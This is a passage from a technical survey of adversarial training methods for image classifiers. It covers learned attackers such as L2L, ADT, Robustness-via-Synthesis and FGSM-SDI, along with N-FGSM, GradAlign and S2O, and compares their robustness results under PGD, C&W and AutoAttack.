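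The image-only version of L2L produces a classifier with almost the clean accuracy of a standard network but practically no robustness to PGD-20, a 20-step attack. With the slim attacker, the classifier still labeled 28.44% of images correctly under FGSM, so testing with only this one-step attack would have made it look somewhat robust.

Attackers that receive the gradient are less exposed to this risk, because their perturbations change with the classifier even when their own weights stay the same. One way to check is to test a classifier against both its own attacker and PGD. If it had learned to resist only its own attacker, its accuracy would be far lower under PGD.

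| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | Own attacker (%) | PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-step L2L | 49.68 | 47.72 |
| Two-step L2L | 52.71 | 52.12 |
| PGD-AT with recurrent attacker, VGG-16 | 43.21 | 42.89 |
| PGD-AT with recurrent attacker, wide network | 46.23 | 45.98 |

The differences are two points or less, which rules out a gross collapse. A subtler specialization is still possible, because PGD on cross-entropy follows the same gradient that these attackers use in training. For example, the slim version of one-step L2L keeps 53.02% under PGD-20, more than the full-size version, but only 42.72% under C&W. The C&W attack in this test may also have been stronger than the one in the main results, in which case the full-size classifiers were never tested against it.

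Jiang and colleagues also combined L2L with adversarial interpolation training, which perturbs an image by comparing its internal features with those of another image and softens its label. On CIFAR-10, the combination scored 80.87% under PGD-20 and 73.46% under 100-step C&W, with 91.65% clean accuracy. These robust scores are unusually high. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the best PGD-20 score without extra training images is 60.68%, for MART with AWP. Without L2L, adversarial interpolation training scores 75.33% under PGD-20 but 61.69% under 100-step C&W, so its apparent robustness depends heavily on the attack. L2L narrows the gap between the two scores but doesn't close it, and figures this high need a much stricter test before anyone relies on them.

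Neither study used AutoAttack or an equally strict ensemble. Jiang and colleagues checked for the five warning signs of gradient masking and found none. They also tried 100,000 random perturbations per image, which hardly lowered accuracy. Both are weak tests for a classifier that may have specialized against gradient attacks. The code for the conference version, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), lists evaluation scripts only for PGD and C&W, although AutoAttack had been available since 2020. No later AutoAttack score for L2L or the recurrent optimizer seems to exist. MART's accuracy was more than seven points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. That difference is as large as two-step L2L's lead over its CIFAR-10 baseline and several times larger than most of the recurrent optimizer's gains.

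## Generators that sample varied perturbations for each image

L2L's attacker computes a single perturbation for each image from the image and its gradient. Other researchers also gave the attacker random noise, so it could generate many different perturbations for the same image. They hoped a classifier trained on varied perturbations would also resist attacks not used in training.

### The argument from variety

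Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, gave two reasons for seeking variety. The first is that training with one attack can leave a classifier vulnerable to other attacks with the same perturbation budget. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers. One training method they tested, feature scattering, uses a single gradient step to push a batch's internal features away from those of the clean images. The feature attack, one of the attacks they used, pulls an image's features towards those of an image from another class. Their worst-case results count an image as robust only if every attack fails.

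| Training method | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD-20 (%) | C&W (%) | Feature attack (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 93.80 | 79.86 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 77.40 | 70.85 | 58.46 | 37.45 | 37.40 |
| PGD-AT | 86.91 | 58.30 | 50.03 | 50.23 | 50.46 | 48.26 |

Feature scattering scores 21 points higher than PGD-AT under PGD-20 but 13 points lower under the feature attack. PGD-AT scores almost the same under PGD-20, C&W and the feature attack, and Dong and colleagues acknowledged that it does not have this problem. The problem is real for some training methods, but it gives little reason to replace PGD.

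Their second reason is that PGD may explore too little of the budget, even from random starting points. When they ran PGD repeatedly on 100 test images, two perturbations of the same image were on average 1.56 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.95 for perturbations from their learned distributions. If every pixel value changed by the full amount allowed under an 8/255 budget, these distances would mean that two PGD perturbations push about 20% of the pixel values in opposite directions, and two learned perturbations about 31%.

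Sampling varied perturbations can help only if PGD misses damaging ones, or if training on varied perturbations regularizes the classifier. If PGD always found the worst allowed perturbation, a classifier that resisted it would resist all the others too.

### Adversarial distributional training

Adversarial distributional training (ADT) replaces the search for one perturbation with a search for a probability distribution p over all allowed perturbations of an image:

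$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_i\;\max_{p_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\},\qquad H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}[\log p(\delta)]$$

The expectation is the average loss over perturbations drawn from p. H is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term.

Without the entropy term, the distribution can collapse to a single perturbation, because an average never exceeds the largest value in it. Suppose an image has only two possible perturbations, with losses of 2.0 and 1.8. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average loss of 1.98, while always choosing the first gives 2.0. The average loss is therefore highest when all the probability is on the worst perturbation, and ADT becomes ordinary adversarial training.

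With the entropy term, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(loss/λ). They are 0.88 and 0.12 for λ = 0.1, and 0.55 and 0.45 for λ = 1. The average loss falls from 2.0 without the term to 1.98 at λ = 0.1 and 1.91 at λ = 1, so a larger λ makes the perturbations more varied but the attack weaker. When Dong and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1, robustness generally improved as λ grew, but too large a value reduced it.

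The explicit version of ADT gives every pixel value its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and draws perturbations as

$$\delta=\epsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r),\qquad r\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

With a budget of 8 levels, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, noise values of −1, 0 and 1 give changes of 3.7, 6.1 and 7.2 levels. As with A2's Gumbel-softmax, the randomness sits in a separate noise term, so gradients can reach μ and σ. For one pixel value, the program estimates the entropy from

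$$-\log p(\delta)=\tfrac12 r^2+\tfrac12\log 2\pi+\log\sigma+\log\big(1-\tanh^2(\mu+\sigma r)\big)+\log\epsilon$$

The log σ term rewards a wider spread. The tanh term penalizes perturbations close to the edge of the budget, falling from 0 when μ + σr is 0 to about −2.65 when μ + σr is 2. For each image in a batch, the program reinitializes μ and σ and takes seven gradient steps on them, averaging over five random samples at each step. It then updates the classifier on perturbations sampled from the resulting distribution.

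That search takes a lot of computation, so Dong and colleagues also built two versions in which a single generator network serves all images. One outputs μ and σ for every pixel value. The other takes 64 random numbers as an extra input and outputs a perturbation directly, so its perturbations can follow a distribution of almost any shape. Both receive the classifier's gradient at the clean image and at its FGSM-perturbed copy, because L2L's image-only attacker had performed so badly. For each batch, the program draws one perturbation per image and updates the classifier and the generator at the same time.

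The generator that outputs perturbations directly has no formula for p, so the program cannot compute its entropy. It uses a lower bound instead:

$$H(p)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log q(z\mid g(z;x))\big]+c$$

Here g is the generator, z its random input and c a constant. The distribution q comes from another network, which predicts z from the perturbation. If the generator ignored z and always produced the same perturbation, it would carry no information about z, and the bound would be low. Raising the bound therefore forces the generator to produce different perturbations for different values of z.

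### What ADT adds to PGD-AT

In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Dong and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with ADT and stopped one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. They then repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, using the early stopping and weight decay of Rice and colleagues.

| Method | Clean, main settings (%) | PGD-100, main settings (%) | Clean, Rice's settings (%) | PGD-100, Rice's settings (%) |
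|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.91 | 49.40 | 86.41 | 54.20 |
| ADT, explicit | 86.89 | 51.69 | 86.49 | 55.01 |
| ADT, generator of μ and σ | 87.82 | 51.26 | 87.27 | 54.58 |
| ADT, generator of perturbations | 88.00 | 51.23 | 87.38 | 54.43 |

In the main experiments, ADT improves accuracy under PGD-100 by about two points and raises the worst-case score over all attacks from 48.26% to 49.81–50.56%. Against the better-tuned baseline, the gain is only 0.23–0.81 points. Better settings and a deeper network improved plain PGD-AT by 4.8 points, more than twice what ADT added in either comparison. Training with the generators still gives almost one point more clean accuracy.

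With a TRADES weight of 6, adding explicit ADT to TRADES also improved both clean accuracy (from 84.02% to 84.66%) and worst-case accuracy (from 52.64% to 54.21%). On CIFAR-100, worst-case accuracy rose from 24.49% with PGD-AT to 27.13% with explicit ADT.

The tests showed no sign of gradient masking. Under the strongest setting of the gradient-free SPSA attack, explicit ADT kept 56.27% accuracy and PGD-AT kept 54.37%, both higher than under PGD. However, the tests did not include AutoAttack, and the gains over the better-tuned baseline are so small that a stricter attack could erase them.

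Explicit ADT takes nearly five times as long per epoch as PGD-AT, which could use the extra time for more attack steps. Gowal and colleagues gained half a point from six extra steps, well over half of explicit ADT's 0.81-point gain, with much less added computation. The generator versions of ADT are more attractive in this respect, because they roughly match PGD-AT's robustness in only a little more than half the time per epoch.

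A comparison with L2L isolates the effect of variety better. Dong and colleagues could not reproduce the published L2L results, so they retrained L2L with ADT's settings, classifier and generator design. L2L then reached 47.14% accuracy under PGD-100, less than PGD-AT, while the two ADT generators reached 51.26% and 51.23%. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for all three generators. Sampling from a distribution therefore seems to help a generator considerably, although much of the gain only offsets the robustness lost by using a generator instead of PGD.

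### Robustness-via-Synthesis: perturbations from noise alone

ADT's generators rely on the classifier's gradients. In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) gave their generator only a vector of 640 random numbers, without the image, the label or a gradient. At any point in training, it therefore draws perturbations for all images from the same distribution. A fully connected layer and three convolutional layers turn the vector into a perturbation the size of the image, which is then clipped to the budget. Baytaş and Deb avoided tanh because it pushed most values to the two extremes and reduced variety.

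The generator's objective does not use cross-entropy. It maximizes the optimal transport distance between the classifier's internal features for a batch of clean images and for their perturbed copies:

$$D=\min_{T}\;\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\big\|f(x)_i-f(x_{\text{adv}})_j\big\|_2^2$$

T is a plan for matching clean images to perturbed ones, with row and column totals fixed so that every image is matched in full. D is the smallest average distance between matched images that any plan can achieve. Suppose two clean images have features 0 and 10, and their perturbed copies have features 4 and 7. Using squared distance, matching each image to its own copy gives (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5, and the crossed matching gives (49 + 36)/2 = 42.5, so D is 12.5. If the perturbation swapped the two features completely, D would be 0 under the crossed matching, although the classifier would probably mislabel both images.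 The generator is therefore not searching for PGD-AT's inner maximum.

Training repeats these steps for each batch:

1. The program draws random vectors, and the generator turns them into perturbations.
2. One gradient step on the generator's weights raises D.
3. The updated generator produces new perturbations.
4. One gradient step on the classifier's weights lowers the cross-entropy on the perturbed images plus D.

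Because D appears in the classifier's loss too, the classifier learns to give clean and perturbed images similar features.

No term in the loss keeps the perturbations varied, so the generator could learn to ignore its random input. To check, Baytaş and Deb generated 100 perturbations for every CIFAR-10 test image and measured how far each one moved the image's features. The distances shrank during training, but their standard deviation did not, so some variety remained. According to the same paper, an earlier method by Jang, Zhao and colleagues, *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (2019), gives its generator the image, its gradient and noise, and trains it with an explicit diversity term. Baytaş and Deb list that method's CIFAR-10 accuracy as 78.91% on clean images and 38.39% under PGD-100, well below their figures for PGD-AT.

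### High PGD scores that do not last

Baytaş and Deb also trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. AdvGAN, the last attack in the table, trains a generator to fool a finished classifier.

| Test | PGD-AT (%) | Robustness-via-Synthesis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.25 | 94.17 |
| FGSM | 62.64 | 79.99 |
| PGD-10 | 47.33 | 65.24 |
| PGD-20 | 45.91 | 57.50 |
| PGD-100 | 45.29 | 48.62 |
| C&W, 20 steps | 46.99 | 41.21 |
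| C&W, 100 steps | 46.54 | 27.54 |
| AdvGAN | 84.98 | 72.44 |

Robustness-via-Synthesis has remarkable clean accuracy, only a quarter of a point below that of a standard network, but its robustness is much less convincing. Increasing the attack from 10 PGD steps to 100 lowers PGD-AT's accuracy by two points and that of Robustness-via-Synthesis by almost 17. Under C&W, its accuracy still drops steeply between 20 and 100 steps, so longer attacks would probably lower it further. With 100 C&W steps, it is already 19 points behind PGD-AT. Its remaining lead under PGD-100 also depends on an old baseline, since the PGD-AT model that Dong and colleagues trained on the same architecture reached 49.40%.

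On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, PGD-AT did better against AdvGAN than training on a generator's varied perturbations. If variety helps, that training should have worked well against AdvGAN, which is also a generator.

Under gradient attacks, the method compares better with PGD-AT on the other two datasets. Against 100 steps of C&W, its accuracy is 38.25% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.87% for PGD-AT, and 46.33% on SVHN, compared with 41.60%. The CIFAR-100 score is hard to trust because the best AutoAttack accuracy in the LAS-AT paper, for a deeper network trained with AWP, was 30.77%.

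An ablation on CIFAR-10 suggests that the generator matters less than the penalty on the classifier's features. Removing D from the classifier's loss reduced accuracy under PGD-20 from 57.50% to 24.55%. Keeping the penalty but training the generator to maximize cross-entropy instead of D reduced it only to 52.01%. Baytaş and Deb did not test the penalty with PGD perturbations or plain random noise, so these results don't show whether the classifier needed a learned generator. Their optimal transport loss comes from feature scattering, whose accuracy was 33 points lower under the feature attack than under PGD-20.

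Baytaş and Deb expected training to take less computation than PGD-AT because the attack takes one step, but they reported no timings. They also described the method as working without input gradients. The generator doesn't receive these gradients, but updating it still requires backpropagating D through the classifier to the perturbed image, which takes about as much computation as one PGD step.

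### An earlier generator that mostly lost to PGD

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, had trained a generator and a classifier together with a simpler objective:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon G_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

The main version of the generator G receives only the image, and a final tanh layer keeps its output within the budget. The classifier tended to overpower the generator, so training used five generator gradient steps for each classifier step. The classifier's loss also included a penalty on the size of the generator's gradient, to keep the two networks from oscillating.

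Baytaş and Deb wrote that this method could not improve robust accuracy over PGD-AT, but the original results are mixed. The table shows accuracy under 10-step PGD, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/256 on the other datasets.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean, PGD-AT (%) | Clean, generator (%) | PGD-10, PGD-AT (%) | PGD-10, generator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98.70 | 99.32 | 92.92 | 87.09 |
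| CIFAR-10, small residual network | 75.30 | 91.08 | 41.16 | 44.28 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 83.50 | 91.32 | 60.15 | 49.55 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 66.68 | 80.21 | 38.36 | 30.27 |

Training with the generator scores three points higher than PGD-AT on the small CIFAR-10 network, although Wang and Yu wrote in their text that PGD-AT had the best accuracy there. PGD-AT is known to do poorly on small networks, and on the wide network it scores more than ten points higher than the generator. The classifier trained with the generator also trains on clean images, which partly explains its high clean accuracy.

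Wang and Yu were mainly interested in black-box attacks, where the attacker cannot inspect the classifier. They computed PGD perturbations on a separately trained standard network and applied them to the small CIFAR-10 classifiers. The classifier trained with the generator had 79.48% accuracy under this attack, compared with 74.23% for the one trained with PGD-AT. Much of that lead comes from the first classifier's higher clean accuracy, since the attack lowered the PGD-AT classifier's accuracy by only about one point.

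Their other experiments suggest why training against such generators works poorly. They froze the small PGD-AT classifier and trained four generators to attack it. Two generators received the image, one received only random noise, and one received only the label. The strongest lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.30% to 70.15%, whereas PGD lowered it to 41.16%. ADT's generators, which receive gradients, are far stronger. They lowered a PGD-AT classifier's accuracy to 50.46% and 50.36%, almost the same as the 50.03% under PGD-20.

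Random input did not help much either. When Wang and Yu trained new classifiers with each of the four kinds of generator, accuracy under PGD was 35.16% with the generator that took noise as input and between 33.38% and 37.70% with the other three. These results and ADT's suggest that variety helps when each sample is also a strong attack, but does not make up for weak attacks.

### Learned perturbation sets

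All these generators work within a fixed pixel budget. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, used a generator to define the budget itself. Dimming a photograph by half can change a pixel from 200 to 100, far beyond 8 levels, yet the objects in it stay the same. Nobody can easily write down a formula for all realistic changes in lighting, so they learned the allowed changes from pairs of images, such as one scene under two different lights:

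$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The generator g turns an image x and a short code z into an altered image. It learns to reproduce real changes rather than to fool a classifier. The attack is still a search for the worst case, but ε limits the norm of z instead of the change in pixel values. PGD can therefore take its gradient steps on z, projecting z back whenever its norm exceeds ε.

Wong and Kolter's generator defines the region that the attack searches, whereas ADT's generator replaces the search. Robust accuracy over a learned set therefore cannot be compared with accuracy at 8/255, and it means little unless the set contains the changes that occur in practice. Wong and Kolter test this by looking for the code that best reproduces a real altered image. For common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur and weather effects, the reconstruction error was 0.005 with the best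 code and 0.029 on average over random codes. Other generators create extra training images, which enlarges the dataset without changing the attack or the perturbation budget.

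## FGSM-SDI: a learned starting point for one-step training

ADT's generators and Robustness-via-Synthesis replace PGD altogether. FGSM-SDI (FGSM with a sample-dependent initialization) uses a much smaller network to produce only the attack's starting point, then takes an ordinary gradient-sign step from there. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed it to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, and describe it in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*. One-step training needs about a fifth of the computation of ten-step PGD, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting.

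### How one-step training collapses

FGSM's single full-budget step works only if the loss keeps rising along the way. Suppose that as one pixel value increases, the loss rises to a peak at 5 levels, then falls below its starting value by 8 levels. The gradient at 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to 8, past the peak. PGD with a step size of 2 moves to 2, 4 and 6, then turns back and stays near the peak. A classifier trained on FGSM examples can lower its training loss by creating such peaks, and it then resists FGSM but not PGD. This is called catastrophic overfitting, and according to *SORA* (2026), it reduces accuracy under PGD to zero within a few epochs.

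Lin followed one such collapse in a thesis chapter that first appeared as a paper in 2023. The run used a random start and a budget of 16/255. Even before the collapse, the attack lowered the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. Their number grew 19-fold in the epoch when the collapse began and reached 66 times its earlier level one epoch later. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 weight updates. Leaving these images out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

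A random start makes the collapse less likely. The usual version, FGSM-RS, starts from uniform noise within the budget, takes a step of 1.25 times the budget, and clips the result. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) cites experiments in which plain FGSM training failed at budgets above 6/255 and FGSM-RS failed at budgets above 9/255. FGSM-RS can also collapse at smaller budgets. In Lin's experiments with a budget of 8/255, it got through 30 epochs without collapsing on an 18-layer network but collapsed on a 34-layer wide network. In Jia and colleagues' 110-epoch run on a ResNet-18, it collapsed after about epoch 70.

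### How the generator and the classifier train together

FGSM-SDI replaces the random noise with the output of a generator g, which receives the image and the sign of its gradient:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,g_\theta\big(x,\ \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_w(x),y)\big)$$

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_w(x+\eta),y\big)\Big)$$

Here θ stands for the generator's weights, w for the classifier's, η for the starting perturbation and δ for the final one. The generator's output lies between −1 and 1, so η is always within the budget. The generator has two convolutional layers with a residual block between them. If that block contains the usual two convolutions, the generator has about 79,000 weights, compared with about 1.6 million for L2L's attacker.

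Suppose the budget and the step size α are both 8 levels and the second gradient is positive for some pixel value. A start of −3 leads to a final change of 5. A start of 3 leads to 11, which clipping reduces to 8, the same result as a start of 0. So when the start and the step have the same sign, the start has no direct effect on that pixel value. It can still affect the whole image, because the second gradient depends on the starting point.

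As in L2L, the two networks train against each other. For each batch, training runs as follows:

1. The program passes the clean images through the classifier and computes the signs of their gradients.
2. In every 20th batch, it also computes a final perturbation and takes one gradient step on the generator's weights to raise the classifier's loss.
3. The generator produces a start for each image, and the program takes one gradient-sign step from there.
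4. One gradient step on the classifier's weights lowers the loss on the perturbed images.

Jia and colleagues tested intervals from 1 to 40 and chose 20, because robustness improved up to that value and then fell slightly. Giving the generator several gradient steps at each update also improved robustness, mainly early in training. It is therefore unclear whether the generator benefits from more training.

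### Three passes per batch instead of eleven

Steps 1, 3 and 4 each take one forward-backward pass through the classifier. The generator is updated once every 20 batches, and each update takes two more passes, which adds 0.1 per batch on average. FGSM-SDI therefore needs 3.1 passes per batch, while ten-step PGD needs 11. The times below are for a ResNet-18 trained for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Classifier passes per batch | Training time (minutes) |
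|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2 | 51 |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 77 |
| FGSM-SDI | 3.1 | 83 |
| Four-step PGD | 5 | 119 |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 178 |
| PGD-AT, ten steps | 11 | 265 |

Training with FGSM-SDI takes 31% as long as with PGD-AT, close to the 28% expected from the pass counts. The term "one-step" understates its computation, because it computes two input gradients for each image, as many as two-step PGD.

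### Accuracy against a random start and PGD-AT

Jia and colleagues tested all models with a budget of 8/255. The CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet results are for the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10.

| Dataset and classifier | Method | Clean (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FGSM-RS | 73.81 | 41.26 | 37.07 | 51 min |
| | FGSM-SDI | 84.86 | 52.18 | 48.50 | 83 min |
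| | PGD-AT | 82.32 | 52.60 | 48.68 | 265 min |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | FGSM-RS | 74.29 | 39.98 | 36.40 | 348 min |
| | FGSM-SDI | 86.40 | 54.60 | 51.17 | 533 min |
| | PGD-AT | 85.17 | 54.87 | 51.67 | 1,914 min |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | FGSM-RS | 49.85 | 21.82 | 18.29 | 70 min |
| | FGSM-SDI | 60.67 | 30.60 | 25.23 | 99 min |
| | PGD-AT | 57.52 | 28.87 | 25.48 | 284 min |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | FGSM-RS | 44.98 | 17.36 | 14.08 | 339 min |
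| | FGSM-SDI | 46.46 | 22.76 | 17.00 | 565 min |
| | PGD-AT | 43.60 | 19.86 | 16.00 | 1,833 min |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FGSM-RS | 53.89 | 0.00 | not given | 44.5 h |
| | FGSM-SDI | 48.51 | 21.61 | not given | 66.8 h |
| | PGD-AT | 49.52 | 21.17 | not given | 211.2 h |

FGSM-SDI's 11-point lead over FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 is mostly due to the long training schedule, in which FGSM-RS collapsed. The best FGSM-RS checkpoint was saved before the collapse and before the learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 105. In a 30-epoch schedule, FGSM-RS didn't collapse and reached 42.92% accuracy under AutoAttack after 15 minutes of training. FGSM-SDI reached 46.21% after 23 minutes, so its lead shrank to 3.3 points. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a similar lead, with 46.31% for FGSM-SDI and 42.80% for FGSM-RS.

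FGSM-SDI's main advantage over PGD-AT is shorter training time. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it trains in roughly a third of the time and is 0.2 to 0.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack, which supports Jia and colleagues' claim of comparable robustness. FGSM-SDI was also more accurate when PGD-AT had a similar amount of training time. PGD-AT took 71 minutes to train for 30 epochs and reached 46.83% accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.12% clean accuracy. FGSM-SDI took 83 minutes to train for 110 epochs and reached 48.50% and 84.86%.

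The evidence for greater robustness than PGD-AT is much weaker. Jia and colleagues point out that FGSM-SDI outperforms PGD-AT under PGD on CIFAR-100, but its 1.7-point lead under PGD-50 becomes a 0.25-point deficit under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, its lead shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.0. Even that 1.0-point lead is uncertain, because PGD-AT scored 2.2 points lower in the LAS-AT paper on the same dataset and architecture. The advantage in clean accuracy is more consistent. FGSM-SDI leads by 1.2 to 3.2 points on these datasets, although it trails by a point on ImageNet.

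### N-FGSM and GradAlign

Two other methods prevent catastrophic overfitting without training an attacker. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the classifier's loss when gradients at different points within the budget differ in direction. This keeps the loss close to linear, so a single step remains a good attack. Because the penalty depends on gradients, training has to differentiate them a second time and takes about three times as much computation as FGSM training.

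N-FGSM costs no more than FGSM. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, changed the random start in two ways. They drew the noise from twice the budget and removed the clipping around the clean image:

$$x'=x+\eta+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_w(x+\eta),y\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}[-2\epsilon,\,2\epsilon]$$

With a budget of 8 levels, noise of 12 plus a gradient step of 8 changes a pixel by 20. Clipping would reduce this change to 8, but it would also reduce the noise alone to 8, so the gradient step would have no effect. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation and apply the attack to the noisy image. Larger perturbations alone do not explain the benefit, because FGSM without noise collapsed even with larger steps.

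Lin compared these methods by training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. For FGSM-SDI, he used the official code and searched for suitable settings at each budget. The robust accuracies below are averages over three runs, measured under 50-step PGD with ten random restarts. Each model was tested at the same budget it was trained with.

| Method | Clean, 8/255 (%) | Robust, 8/255 (%) | Robust, 12/255 (%) | Robust, 16/255 (%) | Seconds per epoch |
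|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 83.91 | 46.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.0 |
| GradAlign | 82.10 | 47.77 | 34.87 | 27.90 | 36.1 |
| N-FGSM | 80.48 | 47.91 | 36.23 | 27.14 | 11.0 |
| FGSM-SDI | 79.28 | 49.26 | 36.56 | 0.05 | not given |
| FGSM-PGI | 77.94 | 52.86 | 5.19 | 4.16 | not given |
| PGD-AT, ten steps | 80.55 | 50.67 | 38.60 | 29.34 | 59.1 |

At the usual budget, FGSM-SDI is 1.35 points more robust than N-FGSM but needs about 55% more passes and has lower clean accuracy. At 16/255 it collapses, while N-FGSM and GradAlign keep more than 27% robust accuracy. At 32/255, N-FGSM became unstable on CIFAR-10 and collapsed on CIFAR-100.

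Lin gives no AutoAttack score for FGSM-SDI, but PGD-AT can serve as a rough common baseline for comparison with Jia and colleagues' results. In 30-epoch training at 8/255, PGD-AT scored 46.95% under AutoAttack in Lin's experiments and 46.83% in Jia's. N-FGSM was 2.5 points below PGD-AT and GradAlign 2.1 points below, while FGSM-SDI was 0.6 points below in Jia's experiments. FGSM-SDI's advantage may be greater on larger networks. With a 34-layer wide network, N-FGSM was four points less robust than PGD-AT under PGD, while FGSM-SDI was 0.3 points less robust in Jia's longer training. These comparisons are approximate because training and testing differed, but FGSM-SDI does better in both at 8/255.

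GradAlign's results in Jia's experiments are less informative because its accuracy of only 4.34% under AutoAttack on Tiny ImageNet probably reflects poor settings. de Jorge and colleagues found that its penalty weight needs tuning for each budget and changes noticeably between datasets, and that some settings produced classifiers that gave nearly the same answer for every image. Lin's N-FGSM model, by contrast, kept 20.73% accuracy under PGD on Tiny ImageNet after 30 epochs, slightly more than the 19.86% of Jia's PGD-AT.

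### Is the learned start necessary?

A learned start is not necessary to avoid catastrophic overfitting, since N-FGSM avoids it at 8/255 with random noise. It is also not sufficient, as the collapse at 16/255 shows. Jia and colleagues' ablation suggests that most of the benefit at 8/255 comes from the extra gradient. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different generator inputs, and the table adds two-step PGD for comparison.

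| Source of the start | Clean, best checkpoint (%) | AutoAttack, best checkpoint (%) | AutoAttack, last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, image only | 73.34 | 36.72 | 0.00 |
| Generator, gradient sign only | 86.08 | 44.26 | 44.26 |
| Generator, both | 84.86 | 48.52 | 47.91 |
| First step of two-step PGD | 86.28 | 44.47 | 44.14 |

Training with the image-only generator still collapsed, although the generator was trained to find damaging starting points. Training did not collapse with either version that received the gradient, or with two-step PGD, which uses the same gradient without a generator.

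The generator seems more useful for robustness. Given only the gradient, it does no better than two-step PGD, but giving it the image as well raises AutoAttack accuracy by four points. Jia and colleagues attribute the gain over two-step PGD to more varied perturbations. The two-step PGD baseline may also be weak. Each step changes a pixel value by 4 levels, so the total change reaches the allowed limit only if both gradients have the same sign, whereas FGSM-SDI's starting perturbation can reach the limit by itself. Against a 50-step PGD attack, two-step training was 5.6 points less robust than PGD-AT in Jia's experiments but only 1.75 points less in de Jorge's.

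The FGSM-PGI results also suggest that a good starting point does not have to come from a trained network. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) says that FGSM-PGI builds its starting point from gradient information accumulated in earlier training iterations. In Lin's comparison at 8/255, its accuracy under PGD was 3.6 points higher than FGSM-SDI's, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. Lin did not report its AutoAttack accuracy, and the two methods may differ in more than their starting points.

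*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a one-step method that reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This is about two points above FGSM-SDI's best result on that architecture, though the training schedules differ. The method collapsed in half of its runs without an added guard, but in none of four runs with it. Only a multi-step version of PGD-AT scored higher than the guarded method in the same comparison.

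A useful control for FGSM-SDI would freeze the generator at its random initial weights while still giving it the image and the gradient. Jia and colleagues did not report such a run, so their four-point gain could come from what the generator learns or simply from a starting point that varies with the image.

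## S2O: PGD perturbations with a penalty on correlated weights

Unlike FGSM-SDI and the other learned attackers, S2O ("second-order statistics optimization") keeps PGD-AT's ten-step attack unchanged and adds a penalty to the loss used to update the classifier's weights. Jin, Yi and colleagues proposed the method in *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (2022) and expanded its theory and experiments in *S2O* (2026).

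S2O adds a penalty meant to reduce correlations among the weights of a layer. A trained network has a single value for each weight, so the correlations are between imagined random deviations from the trained values that leave the loss almost unchanged. Suppose the loss depends only on the difference between two weights. Raising only one of them by 0.1 changes the loss, but raising both by 0.1 does not. The deviations that preserve the loss are those in which the two weights move together, so their deviations are strongly correlated.

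### Random deviations are not attacks

S2O's deviations resemble the weight perturbations that AWP applies during training, but S2O never adds its deviations to the weights it trains. They appear in the theory behind the penalty, and Jin and colleagues also sampled some from trained networks to check whether the penalty had reduced the correlations.

| | What changes | Source of the change | Where it occurs |
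|---|---|---|---|
| PGD perturbation | Pixel values | Gradient steps that raise the loss | Every training batch, and robustness tests |
| AWP perturbation | Weights | One gradient step that raises the loss | Every training batch, then removed |
| S2O deviation | Weights | Random Gaussian noise | The theory, and measurements on finished networks |

S2O and AWP can therefore work together, since S2O only adds a term to the loss.

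### A generalization bound with correlated weight noise
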